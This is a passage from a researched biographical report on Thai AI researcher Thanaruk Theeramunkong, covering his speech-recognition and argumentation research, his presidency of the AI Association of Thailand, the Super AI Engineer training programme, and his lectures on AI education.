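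Theeramunkong worked with Prakasith Kayasith on speech recognition for people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. Speech recognition often works badly for people with dysarthria, though it could be especially useful to those who also have trouble typing. Building a recogniser for one person takes a lot of recording, so Kayasith and Theeramunkong wanted to predict in advance how well it would work.

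Their speech clarity index (Ψ), from 2009, combines consistency, which is how similar a person's recordings of the same word are, and distinction, which is how much recordings of different words differ. As a simplified example, suppose one speaker's recordings of the same word are 2 units apart on average and those of different words are 6 units apart. A speech recogniser should have little trouble telling the words apart. If another speaker's averages are 4 and 5, it will probably confuse many of the words, even if a patient listener finds each one fairly distinct.

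They tested the index on eight speakers with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy and eight without dysarthria, using two kinds of recogniser. They compared its predictions with those from standard articulation and intelligibility tests, in which people judge speech by ear, and concluded that Ψ was a promising predictor. But with only eight dysarthric speakers, one unusual person could change the result considerably.

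The pair published two related measures. The speech confusion index (Φ) appeared in a 2009 journal paper and is based on how easily words are confused with one another. The "pronouncibility index" (Π) followed in 2011 and uses both confusion and the distances between recordings. Kayasith is the first author of all three journal papers.

### Reasons and images

In some of his more recent work, Theeramunkong, Saung Hnin Pwint Oo and Nguyen Duy Hung used formal argumentation, a branch of logic that deals with conflicting rules, to explain a program's conclusions.

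A made-up medical example has two rules. Under the first, a raised enzyme level means a liver disorder, unless the liver is healthy. Under the second, a normal scan means the liver is healthy, unless there is a disorder. If a patient has a raised enzyme level and a normal scan, each rule's conclusion triggers the other's exception, so the rules alone can't determine whether the liver is healthy.

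In a 2020 paper led by Oo, the three researchers dealt with such conflicts by adding probabilities from a naive Bayes model. The system accepts a conclusion only if its probability passes a chosen threshold. A doctor could then see both the rules behind a diagnosis and how strongly the data supported it. The paper's example of diagnosing liver disorders shows that the method can work, but not how often it would be right in a clinic.

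Hung led a 2022 paper on argumentation systems with machine learning components, and Oo led one in 2023 on using argumentation to justify the output of a convolutional neural network. Such networks can classify text or images accurately without giving reasons a person could check. An argument can show that a classification is defensible, but it may not describe how the network reached it.

In *LLaVAC*, Chay-intr, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify posts containing both a picture and text as having positive, neutral or negative sentiment. Thodsaporn Chay-intr, the first author, had also worked with Theeramunkong on the 2019 Thai treebank.

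The researchers started with LLaVA 1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters that takes both images and text. They trained it to give each Twitter post three labels, one for the image, one for the text and one for the two together. They went through the training data only once and used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

Earlier studies had divided the same dataset in different ways, so Chay-intr and his co-authors tested their model on three versions:

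| Division of the data | LLaVAC accuracy | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten divisions | 76.48% | 75.58% |
| One random division | 79.46% | 77.11% |
| Division from a 2023 study | 82.85% | 78.07% |

LLaVAC came first in all three comparisons, but its score varied by more than six points depending on how the data was divided. In the most reliable comparison, an average of ten results, it led by less than one point.

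The three labels seem to have helped. When the researchers trained the model on the combined label alone, accuracy on the random division fell from 79.46% to 78.13%, a small difference for a single division that could partly be luck. The F-measure, weighted by class size, fell further, from 79.00% to 76.05%. As Chay-intr and colleagues acknowledge, different prompt wording could also change the results, and they tested the model only on social media posts. Only one person labelled each post, so another reader might have agreed with some of the model's apparent mistakes.

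## What did he do and argue as president of the AI Association of Thailand?

Theeramunkong was president of AIAT, a learned society for AI researchers and practitioners, by September 2018 and seems to have held the post until about 2024. During that time AIAT ran conferences and started a national training programme, Super AI Engineer. His public talks were mostly about education and how badly Thailand needed people who understood AI.

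### The association and his term

AIAT was founded in October 2015. Theeramunkong's 2018 slides give the founding day as Wednesday 29 October, but the 29th was a Thursday, so the date may be off by a day. The slides don't list the founders, and it is unclear whether he was one of them or when he became president.

The association aimed to promote AI research in Thailand and Asia, hold conferences, publish an international journal, represent Thai AI researchers abroad and advise government and business. By September 2018 it had about 250 members. The same slides list 200 faculty members and 600 junior researchers in Thai AI, so the association was fairly small, although its Facebook page had 11,683 followers. By then it had organised or helped organise several conferences, four contests and a workshop on deep learning, but the slides don't list a journal among its activities.

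Theeramunkong probably stepped down as president in 2024 or early 2025. The best evidence comes from ICBIR, a conference run by the Thai-Nichi Institute of Technology that lists AIAT's president among its honorary chairs. ICBIR listed Theeramunkong as president in 2022 and again on its *Committee* page for 2024, then listed Thepchai Supnithi, a researcher at NECTEC, for 2025. Conference organisers sometimes leave old titles on their pages, but Supnithi was certainly president by October 2025, when Brickinfo's *AIAT's Super AI Engineer Program Celebrates Five Years* quoted him in that role.

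TISCO's undated profile, which lists the presidency among Theeramunkong's current positions, is therefore out of date. No later role for him in AIAT was found.

### Conferences

Theeramunkong was organising conferences well before AIAT existed. When the data-mining conference PAKDD came to Bangkok in April 2009, he was the first-named editor of its proceedings, *Advances in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (Theeramunkong, Kijsirikul and colleagues, 2009). PAKDD also listed him first among the committee members for a separate Thai track. He joined the conference's steering committee the same year, and PAKDD's *Steering Committee* page now lists him as a life member.

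He was one of four developers of Papervue, a conference management system, according to AFNLP's *About System* page from a 2011 conference on natural language processing. Two of the others, Wirat Chinnan and Thanasan Tanhermhong, had written the 2000 paper on Thai character clusters with him and Sornlertlamvanich.

The AI conference PRICAI, whose workshop papers he co-edited, was one of AIAT's first big events when it came to Phuket in 2016. PRICAI lists him and Duc Nghia Pham, of the Malaysian research company MIMOS, as programme chairs for the 2021 conference. He is also on the steering committee, according to PRICAI's undated *Standing Steering Committee* page. Chairing the programme was probably more work, since programme chairs normally run the reviewing and make the final choice of papers.

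AIAT also has its own conference on AI and natural language processing, iSAI-NLP. Theeramunkong and Supnithi were its general co-chairs in 2018, according to iSAI-NLP, so they had worked together for years before one succeeded the other. The conference has continued since his presidency ended. AIAT organised the 2025 meeting in Phuket, the twentieth in the series according to IEEE's *The 20th International Joint Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing*.

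### Super AI Engineer

The largest project of his presidency was a standalone training programme for people who wanted to work in AI. Thailand's Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation funded AIAT and SIIT to run it from 1 May 2020 to 30 April 2021, according to Walailak University's *Congratulations to Mr. Rattanat Ratanaphan* (2020), a notice about a student who won a place. The programme launched on 8 August 2020.

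The programme was meant to produce engineers, researchers and founders of start-ups, some of whom would go on to train the next intake. Applicants had to be Thai, at least 15 years old and able to program in at least one language. They didn't need a degree. The Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand's *Super AI Engineer Development Program* (2020), a set of slides from that July, describes a series of rounds with fewer places in each:

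| Round | Places | Format |
|---|---|---|
| First | at least 360 | six weeks of online classes at weekends |
| Second | at least 100 | two months of training, five or six days a week |
| Internship | not stated | two months at a company or research centre |
| Final | at least 80 | presentations, for a prize of 1 million baht |

Trainees specialised in one of five fields: robotics and control, image processing, signal processing, big data or natural language. Six regional centres each had a quota of first-round places to fill, which kept all the places from going to Bangkok. Trainees who reached the later rounds could receive a monthly living allowance unless an employer had entered them.

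More than 2,059 people applied in the first year, according to AppliedHE's *Thammasat wins Super AI Engineer award*. In the second round, groups worked each week on a different business problem supplied by Thai companies. Trainees who passed chose a company to work for, and the company's assessment counted most towards the final result. Eight people won gold medals, 19 silver and 45 bronze, so about 3.5% of applicants won medals. It is unclear how many completed only the earlier rounds.

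It is hard to say how much of this was Theeramunkong's own work, and none of the programme's documents credits one person with the idea. He was president of one of the two funded organisations and a professor at the other, and he ran the central regional centre jointly with Sanparith Marukatat of NECTEC. The five fields are among the six "base technologies" of AI that he had listed in his 2019 Mahidol lecture. This suggests that he helped design the programme, but colleagues at AIAT may simply have divided up the subject the same way.

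Some of his former co-authors helped run the programme. Nattapong Tongtep, who worked with him on labelling Thai text, ran the southern centre in 2020. Nongnuch Ketui, who worked with him on summarization, was leading the whole programme by 2025 and was also AIAT's first vice president.

The programme grew quickly while he was president. According to NSTDA (2024), the national science and technology agency, it had 15,041 applicants in 2023, about seven times as many as in the first year. In July 2024 AIAT signed an agreement with KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, and DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The Nation's *KBTG Goes 'All In' on AI as Thailand's Tech Titan Bets Big* (2024) reported that the partners wanted the bootcamp and online courses to bring about 6,000 people into the industry each year.

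In the programme's fifth season, in 2025, 12,718 people registered but only 1,700 completed the training, according to Brickinfo. Of these, 1,304 were in a track on using AI tools, 368 in one on building models and 28 in one on research. The shortage Theeramunkong had talked about was mainly of model builders and researchers, and fewer than 400 people completed those two tracks that year. A sixth season began in March 2026, according to The Nation's *Thailand Debuts Super AI Engineer Season 6 for AI Economy* (2026).

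### The ethics white paper

AIAT also produced at least part of a white paper on AI ethics. Theeramunkong cited its third chapter in his 2019 lecture and named Kitsuchart Pasupa, Sanparith Marukatat and Thavida Maneewarn, but not himself, as its authors.

The material he took from it consists of charts of AI publications, comparing Thai universities with one another and Thailand with the rest of Asia. Despite the title, it has little to do with ethics. He had credited the same three people with data on Thai AI in his September 2018 talk, so they had probably started the work by then.

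No copy of the white paper has been found, so it is not known what it recommends, who wrote the other chapters, or whether Theeramunkong wrote any of them. According to NSTDA, more than 5,300 people had taken training on an AI ethics guideline by April 2024, but it is unclear whether that guideline drew on AIAT's paper.

### What he argued in 2018 and 2019

Theeramunkong set out his views on AI and education in his 2018 NECTEC lecture, part of a session on preparing the workforce of the future, and in his 2019 Mahidol lecture. The slides for both are mostly other people's forecasts and news items, so they are better evidence of what he thought worth showing than of what he believed on each point.

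Thanaruk argued that AI and automation would change most kinds of work, that other countries were already training people for this, and that Thailand had to do the same, starting in primary school. In 2018 he pointed to China, which had just published a school textbook on AI, and to Taiwan, which planned to train 1,000 specialists in intelligent technologies and 10,000 people to apply them.

He then gave an example of what Thai children could study over their twelve years of school:

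| School year | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Primary 1 | computing ideas taught without computers, handling data |
| Primary 2–4 | Scratch, a visual programming language, and its version for younger children |
| Primary 5 | programming the micro:bit, a pocket-sized computer |
| Primary 6 | introduction to data science and statistics |
| Secondary 1–2 | Python and data analysis |
| Secondary 3 | simple AI, robots and connected devices |
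| Secondary 4 | linear algebra, optimization, probability and statistics |
| Secondary 5–6 | AI, robotics and data science |

The order makes sense, because pupils learn the mathematics behind machine learning just before they study AI in depth. The plan is also very ambitious, since few school systems teach linear algebra or optimization to 15- and 16-year-olds, and Thailand would have needed thousands of teachers who could do so.

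He didn't think technical skills were enough. The 2019 slides list five skills for surviving the age of AI, taken from a Thai marketing website, including critical thinking, creativity and dealing with people. He also expected AI to change teachers' jobs by marking homework, tutoring pupils and finding what each pupil had misunderstood.

Theeramunkong listed what Thailand as a whole would need to adopt AI: a prepared society and private sector, research, a skilled workforce, infrastructure, retraining and suitable laws. He posed much of the list as questions, such as how Thailand should balance basic and applied research and what industrial standards for AI should look like. The slides don't answer these two questions or propose any particular law.

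He treated risk similarly. In his 2018 slides, he contrasted Elon Musk's fear of unregulated AI with Mark Zuckerberg's optimism without taking a side. He also showed nine ethical issues from a World Economic Forum article, ranging from unemployment and biased machines to loss of control and rights for robots. In 2019 he showed a video about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The slides don't show which of these problems he considered serious.

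### The 72% warning

According to a 2019 lecture slide headed "Thai education must change", up to 72% of young Thais will be out of work in twelve years unless people change their skills, so teachers, young people and society must adapt.

The only source on the slide is an item from ThaiQuote, a Thai news site, dated 12 September 2018. It is unclear who made the prediction or how they arrived at the number, so it shouldn't be treated as Theeramunkong's own. But he chose to show it, and it supported his case.

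There is good reason to doubt the figure. Many forecasts from those years estimated the share of jobs that machines might be able to do. That is very different from the share of people who would become unemployed, because people who lose their jobs often find others and employers don't automate everything they could. The 72% may have started as such an estimate and changed in the retelling, but this is a guess. Counting from the news item, the twelve years end in 2030.

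### What has happened since

Some of the other forecasts he showed now look slow. In one, the consultancy PwC expected systems that make decisions and act on them without human control to arrive in the mid-2030s. Software agents already do this for many tasks, although PwC also had physical work in mind. But Theeramunkong's case for teaching children to code has had influential support. When Andrew Ng visited Bangkok in 2024, he urged parents to teach their children to code, arguing that AI had made a little programming easier to learn and more useful.

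The government has also taken up several items on his list. In September 2020 the higher education ministry and 45 partners set up the Thai AI Consortium to share knowledge and resources and to develop AI courses and skill standards. Thailand's national AI action plan, which two ministries presented in 2022, runs to 2027 and aims for a complete, connected system for developing and using AI. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) examined the country's preparations. Many people were calling for such measures by 2019, and there is no direct evidence that his lectures influenced the ones adopted.

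Theeramunkong spoke as AIAT's president when the consortium began. He called it a "headquarter" where organisations could help one another develop software, and said that AI professionals "will be very much needed in the future", according to QS-GEN's *Thammasat University Joins Thailand AI Consortium for Developing Human Resources*. This is his latest known public statement on AI policy. Searches in Thai found no interviews or statements by him from 2020 to 2026 on AI ethics, regulation or risk, so his current views on those subjects are unknown.
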